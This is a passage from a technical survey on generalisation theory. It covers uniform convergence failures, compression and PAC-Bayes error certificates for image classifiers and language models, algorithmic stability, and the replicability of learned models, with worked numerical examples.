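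The inputs in their example are random bit strings, labelled by whether ones outnumber zeros. An artificial learning method labels every string correctly except those made by flipping every bit of a training string. With 40-bit strings and 10,000 training examples, its risk is at most about one in 100 million. Ordinary uniform convergence fails for the same reason as before. The flipped strings are as likely as the originals, and the classifier mislabels nearly all of them.

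Negrea and colleagues build the surrogate by replacing the first k bits of each training string with random bits and averaging over the possible results. The average model has the same expected risk as the original, but it rarely errs on any particular reversed string, because the random bits seldom match. Their bound on the expected gap between risk and training error is about 7% when k is 20 and about 0.005% when k is 30. They also treat linear regression with noisy answers, where the surrogate is the fit that the same inputs would give without the noise.

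In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear task, the natural surrogate keeps the signal weights and sets the noise weights to zero. It has very few weights, so its own bound is small. Nagarajan and Kolter fairly object that this does not fully explain why the original classifier generalises, since someone still has to prove that the noise weights do little harm. However, the surrogate explains the agreement between runs well. Every run has the same signal weights and differs from the surrogate on only 0.003% of fresh inputs, so any two runs must nearly agree.

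*Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* (Bartlett and Long, 2020) raises a different objection. Nagarajan and Kolter's construction relies on good classifiers that do badly on some datasets, but a guarantee of accuracy only has to exclude bad classifiers that do well on the training set. A one-sided bound, on R − R̂ rather than |R − R̂|, would be enough. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their result does not cover one-sided bounds, but reply that existing techniques in effect prove two-sided ones.

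Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, show why switching to one-sided bounds does little by itself. If every function that training reaches has low risk, R − R̂ is automatically small, but we can only know this by first proving that the risk is low. They looked for a more useful fix in linear regression with a few informative features and a huge number of weak, irrelevant ones. They studied the shortest weight vector that fits the noisy training labels exactly. Its excess risk shrinks to zero as the amount of data grows.

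In that problem, the worst two-sided gap over all weight vectors up to this vector's length grows without limit. Zhou and colleagues conjectured that one-sided bounds fail there too, and Ebtekar and colleagues proved it in 2026. Uniform convergence does work over the class of short vectors that also fit the training data exactly, though neither condition is enough alone. The result also implies that the shortest fits to separate samples must approach each other, because their excess risks limit their mean squared disagreement, as in the conditional-mean bound.

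### Bounds computed from the trained model

A bound can also use properties of the trained network, such as the size of its weights. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested more than 40 such measures on over 10,000 image networks, and some failed badly. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined 24 measures and found at least one experimental setting for each in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change in the generalisation gap.

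Bartlett and Long proved that some looseness in generalisation bounds is unavoidable for the smallest-norm exact fit in linear regression. Their proof compares two cases. In the first, inputs come from a finite list only a few times longer than the training set, so many training inputs recur at test time. Because the model has memorised their noisy labels, its excess risk stays above a constant. In the second, inputs never recur, so the memorised noise does almost no harm and the excess risk shrinks towards zero.

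Bartlett and Long show that both situations can produce the same distribution of trained models once the answers to repeated inputs are averaged. A bound that depends only on the model, n and δ must be large enough to hold in the first situation, so at most sample sizes it is too large for the second by at least a constant. The proof assumes only that the bound does not worsen sharply with more data.

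Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, extended the argument to bounds that also use the training data. Suppose a class of models can label a finite set of images in every possible way, and the training set contains half of them. A model fits all the training labels. If it also matches the true labels on the other half, its risk is zero. If those labels are coin flips, it gets about half of them wrong, and its risk is about 25%. The model and the training data can be identical in both cases, so any formula based only on them must give the same estimate, which is off by at least about 12.5 percentage points in one of the cases.

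The example also applies to disagreement between runs. One training method might always fill in the unseen labels the same way, while another fills them in at random. Two runs of the first method on the same data never disagree, while two runs of the second disagree on about 25% of images. Yet both methods can produce the same model from the same training data.

Knowing the training method helps, but Gastpar and colleagues prove that if a method learns certain tasks well, no bound for it can be tight on every distribution. They illustrate this with parity tasks, where the label depends on whether a chosen set of bits contains an even number of ones. Two different parity rules disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a learned parity rule has a risk of either 0 or 50%. For a broad group of deterministic methods with too little data to identify the rule, any way of estimating risk will, for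 some parity rule, be off by at least 25 percentage points on at least 32% of training sets.

These results do not apply to held-out test data, because such data provide information that the training set does not. A bound can also be tight under suitable assumptions about the distribution or the training method. Gastpar and colleagues recommend stating those assumptions explicitly, and accept that others may reasonably not care whether a bound is tight in every case.

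By 2026 researchers still disagreed about how much of deep learning uniform convergence can explain. Ebtekar and colleagues write that it "remains unclear after much investigation" whether such explanations apply to practical networks, and cite evidence on both sides. The favourable evidence includes PAC-Bayes and compression bounds, some of which are non-vacuous for networks with far more weights than training examples. Sterkenburg and colleagues criticise the main alternative explanation, that training prefers simple functions among those that fit the data. They know of no theorem that connects an individual function's simplicity to good generalisation in the way the classical theorems do for the simplicity of a whole class.

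## Networks with certified error bounds

Bounds based on class size are too loose for large networks because they add the same margin to the training error of every function the network could compute. Two other kinds of bound give informative limits on the error of real networks by allowing some functions a smaller margin than others. In a compression bound, the margin is small for a model with a short description. In a PAC-Bayes bound ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"), it is small for a model that still works when its weights vary substantially. Both kinds give an error limit, often called a certificate, for one particular trained model. That model is usually a compressed or randomised version of the network that would be used in practice.

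### The cost of a description

Before seeing any data, fix a code that gives every possible model its own string of bits, with no string forming the beginning of another. If L(h) is the length of model h's string, the values 2^(−L(h)) add up to at most 1. The union bound in the previous section divided the failure probability δ equally among all functions. We can instead allow model h a share of δ·2^(−L(h)), and the total is still at most δ. Hoeffding's inequality then gives the basic compression bound, in the form used by Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, every model h satisfies

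R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

With 50,000 training examples and a description of one kilobyte, or 8,192 bits, the margin is about 24 percentage points at 95% confidence. For a network with 11 million weights stored in 16 bits each, the margin is about 3,500 points. A margin of 5 points would require a description of about 45 bytes.

### The cost of a cloud of weights

A PAC-Bayes bound covers a randomised network, which draws new weights from a probability distribution Q for every prediction. The cost depends on how far Q is from a prior P, a distribution over weights fixed before training. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, use this version. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

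kl( R̂(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) ) / (n − 1).

R̂(Q) and R(Q) are the training error and risk, averaged over weights drawn from Q. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) is the same divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities q and p. The certificate is the largest R(Q) that satisfies the inequality.

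A cloud's KL divergence from the prior depends partly on how precisely its weights must be set. Suppose a single weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and training moves it to 1. If the weight must stay within about 0.1 of that value, it adds 2.3 nats to the divergence. If it can vary by about 0.5, it adds 0.8 nats. A weight that the network doesn't need can keep its prior distribution and add nothing.

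Dziugaite and Roy trained six networks to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9 in the MNIST dataset. They then ran gradient descent on the bound, adjusting the centre and spread of each weight's distribution, with the prior centred on the random starting weights. For a network with one hidden layer and 471,000 weights, the divergence was 5,144 nats, or about 0.01 nats per weight. With 55,000 training images, the right-hand side of the inequality is 0.094. The randomised network had a training error of 2.8%, and the largest risk consistent with these figures is 16.1%.

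The randomised network had a measured test error of 3.4%. Across all six randomised networks, the certified upper bounds on test error ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%, at 96.5% confidence, while the measured test errors ranged from 3.2% to 3.5%. The original networks, before randomisation, had lower test errors of 1.3% to 1.8%, but the theorem doesn't cover them. On random labels, the divergence rose to 201,131 nats and the bound was vacuous.

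### Image classifiers of about a kilobyte

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) gave the first non-vacuous bound for a network trained on ImageNet, a harder task than two-class digits. It compressed trained networks by standard engineering methods and certified an error of at most 96.5%. The paper calls its bounds "far from tight" and estimates that a useful bound would require compressing a network with 10% training error to 30 kilobytes, about a tenth of the size achieved. By the formula above, with about 1.28 million training images, that would certify an error of at most 36% for a network whose actual error is 30%.

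Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, obtained much shorter descriptions by restricting training from the start. They wrote the weights as

θ = θ₀ + Pw,

where θ₀ is a random starting point, P here is a random matrix, and w is a short list of numbers. A seed chosen in advance generates θ₀ and P, so only w needs describing. For CIFAR-10, w had 3,500 entries, each rounded to one of seven values. With shorter codes for the commoner values, the whole description took 1.2 kilobytes.

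The certified error for CIFAR-10 was 58.2% at 95% confidence, compared with 90% for guessing. By the simple formula, the compressed network's 1.2-kilobyte description contributes about 26 points, and its errors on its own training images contribute roughly 32. Lotfi and colleagues used a slightly tighter formula. The certified error was 11.6% for MNIST with all ten digits, 94.6% for CIFAR-100 and 93.5% for ImageNet. Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet reduced the CIFAR-10 figure to 35.1%, because the description then only has to cover what changed afterwards.

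### Language models

These formulas do not apply directly to language models, because the tokens in a text (words or parts of words) are not independent and the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, has no upper limit. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) dealt with the dependence between tokens by counting each document as one example. To limit the loss, they used smoothing, which mixes the model's predictions with a small share α of uniform guessing over the vocabulary of V tokens. Every token then has a probability of at least α/V, so the loss cannot exceed log₂(V/α) bits.

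Researchers trained a highly compressible version of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on web pages. The certified upper bound on its loss was 12.12 bits per token, compared with a loss of 10.53 measured on new documents and 15.62 for random guessing. A loss of 12.12 bits means giving the correct token a typical probability of about 1 in 4,500. The same design trained normally reached 4.35 bits, or about 1 in 20, but its certified bound of 70.76 bits was vacuous because it was worse than random guessing. The compressible model often wrote ungrammatical text.

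Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, avoided such severe compression by counting tokens instead of documents. Their theorem keeps each training context fixed and considers what would happen if only the next token were drawn again. With losses in nats, it has the form

certified loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + rounding loss.

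C is essentially the length of the model's description, in nats, divided by the number of training tokens, and Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. The √(2C) term is a penalty for smoothing, and the last term is the increase in loss from storing the weights in fewer bits.

Finzi and colleagues consider a typical case with three bits per weight, 20 training tokens per weight (roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computing) and a vocabulary of 50,000. C is about 1/9, and the terms after the training loss add up to about 1.8 nats. The training loss is about 2 nats, so the certified bound is about 3.8 nats. This is nearly twice the training loss, but it is still informative because guessing gives a loss of about 11 nats.

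The bound was evaluated at 99% confidence on the Pythia models, a family of open language models, with weights rounded to four bits. The largest model, with 12 billion weights, was left out because the rounding failed. The certified loss fell as the models grew, partly because training loss fell and partly because Σ and the rounding loss declined. The largest term, C ln V, did not shrink, because four bits per weight and a fixed number of tokens per weight keep C constant.

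This certificate applies to a rounded and smoothed model, and only to new next tokens in contexts from the training data. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the step from new tokens to whole new texts still needs an explanation.

Qiu and colleagues reduced C itself by describing how to train a model instead of listing its weights. Their method uses a teacher trained on real text and a student, the model to be certified.

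1. The student generates many candidate training texts, using random numbers from a known seed.
2. The teacher selects one of them, by a rule that makes the selected texts follow the teacher's own distribution.
3. The code records only the position of the selected text in the list. This takes about as many bits as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between teacher and student, so it costs little when they nearly agree.
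4. The student trains on the selected text, and the process repeats.

Anyone with the seed and the recorded positions can rebuild the student exactly, without the teacher. For students trained on 2 billion single characters of web text, the certified loss fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per character as the student grew from 1.7 million to 247 million weights. Guessing uniformly among the 96 characters would give a loss of 4.56. With 20 training characters per weight, the certified loss of the largest of these students was 0.26 nats above its training loss. Qiu and colleagues also certified models of up to a billion weights on ordinary word-fragment tokens, with a better bound than four-bit rounding would give even if the rounding did not make the model worse.

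These certificates also hold at 99% confidence and concern redrawn tokens in training contexts. They cover the student, not the teacher. The theorem requires only that a code of that length exists, so nobody has to write it out. Doing so would mean finding the selected candidates, which would take time exponential in the divergence.

Other work applies compression to later stages of a language model's development. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers training by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers, where the data depend on the model's current behaviour. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) covers the search for a good prompt with the weights fixed. Even a short prompt can take too many bits to give a useful bound on a small dataset. Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 take about 312 bits if all prompts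 are equally likely in advance. With 100 examples, the simple formula gives a margin of 105 percentage points, which guarantees nothing. A prior that favours plausible prompts gives them shorter codes.

### Certificates for unmodified classifiers

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, carried a certificate over from a compressed or randomised model to an ordinary one. If h is the certified model and f the network of interest, the triangle inequality gives

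R(f) ≤ R(h) + disagreement rate of f and h.

Fresh unlabelled inputs are enough to bound the last term. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with a test error of 5.84%, the bound totalled 35.1% with a compressed h and 28.1% with a randomised one, at 99% confidence. Disagreement accounted for 14 or 15 percentage points of each total. The certified models also had a head start, because each began as an ordinary network trained on at least half of the training set, and the bound's complexity penalty counted only later changes.

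Bazinet and colleagues got a better certificate with a simpler choice of h, an ordinary network trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest. This gave an error bound of 17.4% for the ResNet-18. The bound combines h's held-out error with its measured disagreement with the ResNet-18, and has no term for the model's complexity.

Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, obtained tighter figures, also from held-out data. They divided the training set into five parts and trained a network on four of them. On the fifth, they tested a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by looking at the training images with the most similar activity in the network's last hidden layer. Their bound on the error of a network trained on all five parts is the sum of three terms:

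- the error of the nearest-neighbour classifier;
- its disagreement with the network trained on four parts;
- the disagreement between that network and the one trained on all five, measured on unlabelled images.

Each term includes an allowance for sampling error. At 95% confidence, the certificate for a ResNet-50 was 12.4% on CIFAR-10 and 44.6% on CIFAR-100. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the certificate was 8.0 percentage points above the measured test error.

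The nearest-neighbour step isn't needed just to get a low error bound. The fifth part of the data could test the four-part network directly, and by the triangle inequality the result would never exceed the sum of the first two terms. The step is useful as a diagnosis. When Göring and colleagues deliberately broke up the clusters that images of one class form in the last hidden layer, the network still fit all its training labels but no longer generalised.

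### From one certificate to two models

If two classifiers each have a certified error of at most e, they disagree on at most a fraction 2e of fresh inputs. The table shows this bound for published figures, assuming a second network with the same certificate as the first.

| Certified classifier | Data | Certified error | Limit on disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised network (Dziugaite and Roy) | MNIST, two classes | 16.1% | 32% |
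| Compressed network (Lotfi and colleagues) | MNIST, ten classes | 11.6% | 23% |
| Compressed network (Lotfi and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | none |
| Compressed network, pretrained (Lotfi and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 35.1% | 70% |
| ResNet-18, via a randomised network (Bazinet and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 28.1% | 56% |
| ResNet-50 (Göring and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 12.4% | 25% |
| ResNet-50 (Göring and colleagues) | CIFAR-100 | 44.6% | 89% |
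| Compressed network (Lotfi and colleagues) | ImageNet | 93.5% | none |

A certified error bound must be below 50% to limit disagreement at all. Two bounds that each hold with 95% confidence are guaranteed to hold together with only 90% confidence. The best CIFAR-10 entry allows disagreement on a quarter of images, whereas the retrained ResNets described earlier disagreed on between 5% and 11%. These bounds therefore prove some agreement on easy tasks, but much less than has been measured in experiments.

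A compression bound can give a tighter limit on disagreement if we apply it directly to the pair of models, as with the small network in the previous section. Two models with descriptions of 1.2 kilobytes each have a joint description of 2.4 kilobytes. With 50,000 training images, their disagreement on fresh images exceeds their disagreement on the training images by at most 37 points, at 95% confidence. If they disagreed on 20% of the training images, the limit would be 57%. Adding the two CIFAR-10 certificates of 58.2% gives no limit, because the sum exceeds 100%.

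Language models are most naturally compared by the probabilities they predict. Suppose two models' certified losses are each at most *a* nats above the lowest loss that any predictor could reach on the same contexts. By Pinsker's inequality, which relates Kullback-Leibler divergence to differences in probability, the probabilities they give to any set of next tokens differ by at most √(2*a*) on average. When *a* is 0.5, this limit reaches 1 and excludes nothing. Finzi and colleagues calculate a typical margin of 1.8 nats, far above 0.5. The 0.26 nats in Qiu and colleagues' character experiment would give a limit of 0.72, but only if the training loss were already the lowest possible.

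Measuring disagreement directly gives much stronger guarantees. Bazinet and colleagues took language models that classify product reviews and compared them with versions rounded to four bits. Both the originals and the rounded versions were too large for a useful compression certificate. Using only unlabelled reviews, the researchers still showed that the best rounded versions disagreed with the originals on at most about 2% of inputs.

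### What a certificate adds to a held-out test

A held-out test also gives tighter limits on error. Dziugaite and Roy's networks had an error of around 3% on the 10,000 test images, while the PAC-Bayes bound was 16% or more. A bound computed from training data is useful because it can help explain why a network generalises, by identifying a property of the trained model that is enough to guarantee low error.

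A low error bound does not always explain why a network generalises. Lotfi and colleagues' 2022 paper also reports bounds of 16.6% for CIFAR-10 and 40.9% for ImageNet, far below those in the table. To get them, they trained a network normally on part of the data, centred the prior on that network, and computed the bound on the rest. The best result came when the network did not change at all after the first stage. The bound was then equivalent to an ordinary validation test, and the theorem did not cover any of the learning. Lotfi and colleagues therefore argue that only priors chosen without the data can account for the whole of learning.

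With such priors, compressed size varies with features that should affect generalisation. On CIFAR-10, convolutional networks, which process neighbouring pixels together, had shorter descriptions than fully connected networks with the same number of weights. This advantage disappeared when Lotfi and colleagues scrambled the pixels. When they shuffled the labels, every certified error bound was 100%. No compression method could have avoided that result, because random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes contain about 166,000 bits. A model that reproduces them all needs a description about that long, which makes the margin 107 percentage points.

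The bounds also bear on whether networks generalise because they see training examples in random order. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Lotfi and colleagues certified error bounds of 74.7% with the usual small random batches and 75.3% when every step used the entire training set. The randomness evidently isn't needed for generalisation at that level, but the bounds are so loose that the two methods could still differ in test error.

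The explanation is incomplete in other ways. In the 2022 experiments, smaller networks had better certified error bounds, although larger ones usually generalise better. But with their newer compression method, Qiu and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer bits to reach the same loss, so the earlier pattern may have come from the method used in 2022. Neither result explains why training finds compressible functions.

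Two models can also disagree when both have short descriptions. In the earlier coin-flip task, the two optimal classifiers disagree on 40% of inputs, yet each takes only a few more bits to describe than the rule itself, because it adds just one fixed answer for all the coin flips. With enough data, a compression bound certifies that both have close to the lowest possible error.

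## Learning a threshold on a line, and what stability guarantees

The certified error bounds for image classifiers are well above the measured errors, so we can learn little from them about how closely two runs agree. In a simple problem, we can calculate the agreement exactly. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Inputs above an unknown change point are positive, and the rest are negative. The learner receives n labelled examples and puts its threshold midway between the largest negative example and the smallest positive one.

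### Error and disagreement of the midpoint learner

Let L and R be the distances from the true change point to the nearest examples on its left and right. The calculation assumes that n is large and that the change point is not too close to 0 or 1.

1. The chance that no example falls within a distance t on a given side is (1 − t)ⁿ, or about e^(−nt). L and R therefore have nearly exponential distributions, each with a mean of 1/n, and are almost independent.
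2. The learned threshold misses the change point by |R − L|/2, and the learner mislabels exactly the inputs in between.
3. Exponential distances have no memory, so the further of the two examples is on average another 1/n beyond the nearer one. The average error is half of this, 1/(2n), and the error also has an exponential distribution.
4. In half of all pairs of runs, the two thresholds are on opposite sides of the change point. The runs then disagree wherever either of them errs, which is 1/n of inputs on average. In the other half, the thresholds are on the same side, and the runs disagree only between them. By the argument in step 3, this gap averages 1/(2n). The overall average is 3/(4n).

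With 1,000 examples, a run is wrong on 0.05% of inputs, and two runs disagree on 0.075%. Adding the two runs' error rates would give an upper limit of 0.1% on their disagreement.

The two runs still output the same function with probability zero, because their thresholds vary continuously. An input at the change point gets opposite labels in half of all pairs of runs, however large n is.

The learner also works when the inputs are not evenly spread. Its error can exceed α only if a region of probability α next to the change point contains no examples. The region could be on either side, so with n examples the chance of this is at most 2e^(−αn). For 1% error with 95% confidence, 369 examples are enough on any distribution.

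### Uniform stability

Most of the examples have no effect on the learned threshold. In *Stability and Generalization*, Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) developed a general theory of this kind of insensitivity. A learning method has uniform stability β if removing any one example from any training set changes the loss on every possible example by at most β. Replacing an example then changes the loss by at most 2β.

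A method with a small β has a small expected gap between training loss and risk. The proof swaps a training example for a fresh one.

1. Let z be an example in the training set S, and let z′ be a fresh example. Let S′ be the same training set with z′ in place of z.
2. The expected risk is the expected loss on z′ of the model trained on S.
3. The expected training loss is the expected loss on z of the model trained on S. Since z and z′ come from the same distribution, exchanging them changes nothing, so this equals the expected loss on z′ of the model trained on S′.
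4. The expected gap is therefore the expected difference in loss on z′ between two models whose training sets differ in one example. Stability limits this difference to 2β.

If the loss is never more than M, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

R ≤ R̂ + 2β + (4nβ + M) √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

With M = 1, β = 1/n and 10,000 examples, the margin is about 6.1 percentage points at 95% confidence. The formula does not depend on the number of functions in the class. Bousquet and Elisseeff proved that β shrinks in proportion to 1/n for several methods that add a complexity penalty to the training loss. They note that methods that only minimise training error are not stable in this sense, so the theory doesn't apply well to networks that fit their training data exactly.

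The stability guarantee also fails for the midpoint learner. When the loss is 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one, β can only be 0 or 1. Removing one of the two examples nearest the change point moves the threshold slightly, and some input then changes from right to wrong. β is therefore 1 and the bound is vacuous, even though the learner is wrong on only 0.05% of inputs.

An average measure of stability describes this learner better. A randomly chosen example is one of the two nearest the threshold with probability 2/n, and removing one of those two moves the threshold by 1/(2n) on average. The thresholds learned before and after removal therefore disagree, on average, on a fraction 1/n² of inputs, or one in a million when n is 1,000. Bousquet and Elisseeff also consider an average version of stability, but it gives weaker bounds. For classifiers with numerical outputs, they keep the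 uniform version and replace the all-or-nothing loss with one that changes gradually near the cutoff.

### Stability of stochastic gradient descent

Most neural networks learn by some form of stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly picks a training example and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on it. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) proved in *Train faster, generalize better* that this procedure is stable if training is short enough. By their definition, training is stable if replacing one training example changes the loss only slightly, averaged over the random choices made in training.

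Their simplest result is for convex losses, which have no separate valleys in which training could get stuck. Suppose that the slope of the loss is never more than L and that the step sizes ηₜ are below a limit set by the loss's curvature. After T steps, the stability is at most

(2L²/n) · (η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T).

To prove this, Hardt and colleagues imagine training on two datasets that differ in one example, with the same random choices. At most steps, both runs use an example that the datasets share. Because the loss is convex, such a step never moves the two sets of weights further apart. With probability 1/n, the step uses the example that differs, which adds at most 2Lηₜ to the distance. Adding up the steps bounds the expected distance between the weights, and multiplying that bound by L bounds the expected difference in loss.

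With 10,000 examples, L = 1 and steps of 0.01, one pass through the data gives a stability of 0.02, and ten passes give 0.2. If the loss curves upwards by at least a fixed amount γ everywhere, Hardt and colleagues show that the stability is at most 2L²/(γn), however long training lasts.

The loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights, so even a step on a shared example can move the two runs further apart. If s is the maximum curvature, a step can multiply the distance between them by up to 1 + sηₜ. Over many steps, a tiny difference can become very large, which fits the earlier finding that changing one bit alters a deep network but hardly affects a linear model.

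Hardt and colleagues therefore require the step size at step t to shrink at least as fast as c/t. The runs are identical until they reach the example that differs, and by then the steps are usually small. The limit on stability after T steps is then of the order of T^(q/(q+1))/n, where q = sc. Training 100 times as long increases this limit tenfold when q is 1 and about 63-fold when q is 9. Networks often train with large steps for much longer than this condition allows.

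### From stable loss to matching predictions

A perfectly stable method can still produce different models on different runs. Suppose a method ignores its data and tosses a coin to choose between labelling every input positive and labelling every input negative. Changing a training example doesn't affect its expected loss, so its stability in Hardt and colleagues' sense is zero, the best possible value. Yet half of all pairs of runs disagree on every input.

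Stability also concerns a change to a single example, whereas an independent run may use an entirely new dataset. For the midpoint learner with 1,000 examples, a fresh dataset causes 750 times as much disagreement as removing one example. In general, turning one dataset of n examples into another takes n replacements. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and each replacement can change it by up to 2/n, these bounds add up to 2, but the loss can't change by more than 1 anyway.

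An inequality by Steele, which Bousquet and Elisseeff quote, avoids both problems for some deterministic methods. The variance of any quantity calculated from n independent examples is at most half the sum of the expected squared changes from replacing each example in turn. If removing an example changes a model's output on any input by at most β, the variance of that output is at most 2nβ². The mean squared disagreement between two runs trained on independent samples is twice the variance, so it is at most 4nβ².

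Bousquet and Elisseeff give β = 1/(2λn) for the output of a support vector machine, a classifier that penalises complex functions with strength λ, when the inputs are suitably scaled. The mean squared disagreement is then at most 1/(λ²n), which is 0.01 for λ = 0.1 and n = 10,000 examples. The same argument would work for neural networks if someone proved that their outputs were this stable, but the non-convex theorem does not show that.

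### Differential privacy and replicability

Differential privacy is a stronger kind of stability, designed to protect the people whose records are in a dataset. Bun, Gaboardi and colleagues (2023), in *Stability is Stable*, compare it with several related properties. A randomised method A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one record and any set O of possible outputs,

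P[A(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · P[A(S′) ∈ O] + δ.

With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, changing one person's record can make any outcome at most about 10.5% more likely. The outcome is the whole trained model, so this limit covers its predictions as well as its loss. However, the coin-tossing method is perfectly private, and the definition still covers only a change to one record.

Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility in Learning*, introduced a definition that deals with both problems. A method is ρ-replicable if, for every distribution,

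P[A(S₁; r) = A(S₂; r)] ≥ 1 − ρ,

where S₁ and S₂ are separate samples and r is a string of random bits that both runs share. The outputs must be identical. Sharing the bits settles the coin toss, since both runs then see the same result. Replicability also implies generalisation. A replicable method's output hardly depends on which sample it received, so its training set is almost as good as a held-out test set.

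Shared bits can also remove small differences between runs. Impagliazzo and colleagues do this by rounding numerical estimates to a randomly positioned grid. Suppose two midpoint learners share a grid with cells 0.015 wide, and each moves its threshold to the middle of its cell. With 1,000 examples, the original thresholds are 0.00075 apart on average, so a cell boundary falls between them about 5% of the time. In the other 95%, the runs output exactly the same function, but the rounding raises the average error from 0.05% to about 0.4%.

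A fixed grid would not be enough, because if the change point lay on a boundary, the runs would often end up in different cells, however much data they had. Chase, Moran and Yehudayoff (2023) show in *Replicability and stability in learning* that replicable methods must be randomised except in trivial cases. They also show that for many tasks, the probability of identical outputs cannot be brought arbitrarily close to 1 without shared random bits.

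### Why nobody can learn thresholds replicably

The grid works because the inputs are evenly spread. If they all lay between 0.5 and 0.500001, a single cell could contain every input, and rounding the threshold would ruin the classifier. A finer grid would fail on an even narrower distribution. The learner could estimate a suitable scale from the data, but then the two runs would have to produce exactly the same scale, which is similar to the original problem of producing the same threshold.

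The proof that no method can succeed on every distribution has two parts. First, Bun and colleagues show how to turn a replicable method into a private one. They run it on several separate samples with the same random bits, so most of the outputs are identical. Changing one record affects only one output, so a standard private procedure can select the most common output.

Second, Alon, Livni and colleagues (2018), in *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension*, prove that no private method can learn thresholds over all real numbers. Their proof uses Ramsey's theorem, a result from combinatorics, which implies that every learning method has a large set of points on which its predictions depend almost entirely on how the inputs and training examples are ordered, not on their exact positions. To be accurate on these points, the method must become noticeably more likely to answer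 "positive" as the input passes one of the training examples. Moving that example moves the change with it, so the output reveals where the example was, which privacy rules out when there are enough possible positions.

For thresholds over N ordered points, Alon and colleagues show that a private learner needs at least a constant times log* N examples. The function log* N counts how many times you must take the logarithm of N before the result is 1 or less. It has no upper limit, but it grows so slowly that it is only 5 when N is 2^65,536. This lower bound is therefore small on a computer, where the number of points is finite. Known methods can need far more data. Impagliazzo and colleagues' replicable method for finding an approximate median, which can also make threshold learning replicable, uses a sample size that includes the factor (3/τ²)^(log* N). For a tolerance τ of 0.1 and 64-bit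 inputs, this factor is about 2 trillion.

A class is privately or replicably learnable if and only if its Littlestone dimension is finite. This dimension is the largest number of yes-or-no questions of the form "what is the label of x?", each chosen after the previous answer, for which every sequence of answers fits some function in the class. For thresholds on the real line, the dimension is infinite because the next question can always be about the midpoint of the interval where the threshold could still lie. Their VC dimension, which determines whether ordinary learning is possible, is only 1.

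A linear classifier with a single input is a threshold, so the impossibility extends to linear classifiers and to any class of neural networks that can compute every threshold on the real line. But Impagliazzo and colleagues give a replicable method for linear classifiers when no input lies within a margin τ of the boundary. Its sample size grows as τ^(−76/9), so halving the margin takes about 350 times as much data.

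### The price of identical outputs

Exact replicability is possible for every finite class. Bun and colleagues show that any private method with finitely many possible outputs can be converted into a replicable one whose sample size is roughly the square of the original's. The conversion uses correlated sampling, in which two runs go through the same random list of candidate outputs, each paired with a random number between 0 and 1. Each run picks the first candidate whose number is below the probability that the run gives it. If the two runs have similar probability distributions over outputs, they usually pick the same candidate.

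This can take an impractical amount of computation. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Bun and colleagues give a task with a fast private method but no fast replicable one. The data are encryptions of a single hidden bit, and the task is to output any encryption of that bit. A private method can pick one and rerandomise it to get a new encryption of the same bit. A replicable method would output the same encryption for every sample of a given bit, which would let anyone break the encryption.

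Larsen, Mathiasen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Replicable Realizable PAC Learning*, studied how much data exact replicability needs in the realisable case, where some function in the class labels every input correctly. They constructed finite classes H for which any replicable method needs at least about

(ln |H|)^(3/2) / α

examples to reach error α, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. Ordinary learning needs about ln |H| / α. When ln |H| is 10,000, replicability therefore takes roughly 100 times as much data.

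The hard problem is a repeated version of the threshold task. It consists of many circles of points, and the positive labels fill about half of each circle from an unknown starting point. If the sample is small, shifting some of the starting points by one place usually leaves every training label unchanged, so the method gives the same output. Larsen and colleagues follow many such shifts to show that a replicable method would have to give the same output for two functions that are so different that no single output can be accurate on both.

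They also found a method for these problems that needs about (ln |H|)^(3/2)/(ρα) examples, so the lower bound is nearly the best possible for them. No one knows yet whether other finite classes need (ln |H|)² instead. With noisy labels, where no function in the class has to be perfect, that quadratic rate is known to be nearly optimal. *Replicable Composition* (2026) gives further upper bounds for finite classes and for infinite classes with a finite Littlestone dimension.

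### Agreement on most inputs

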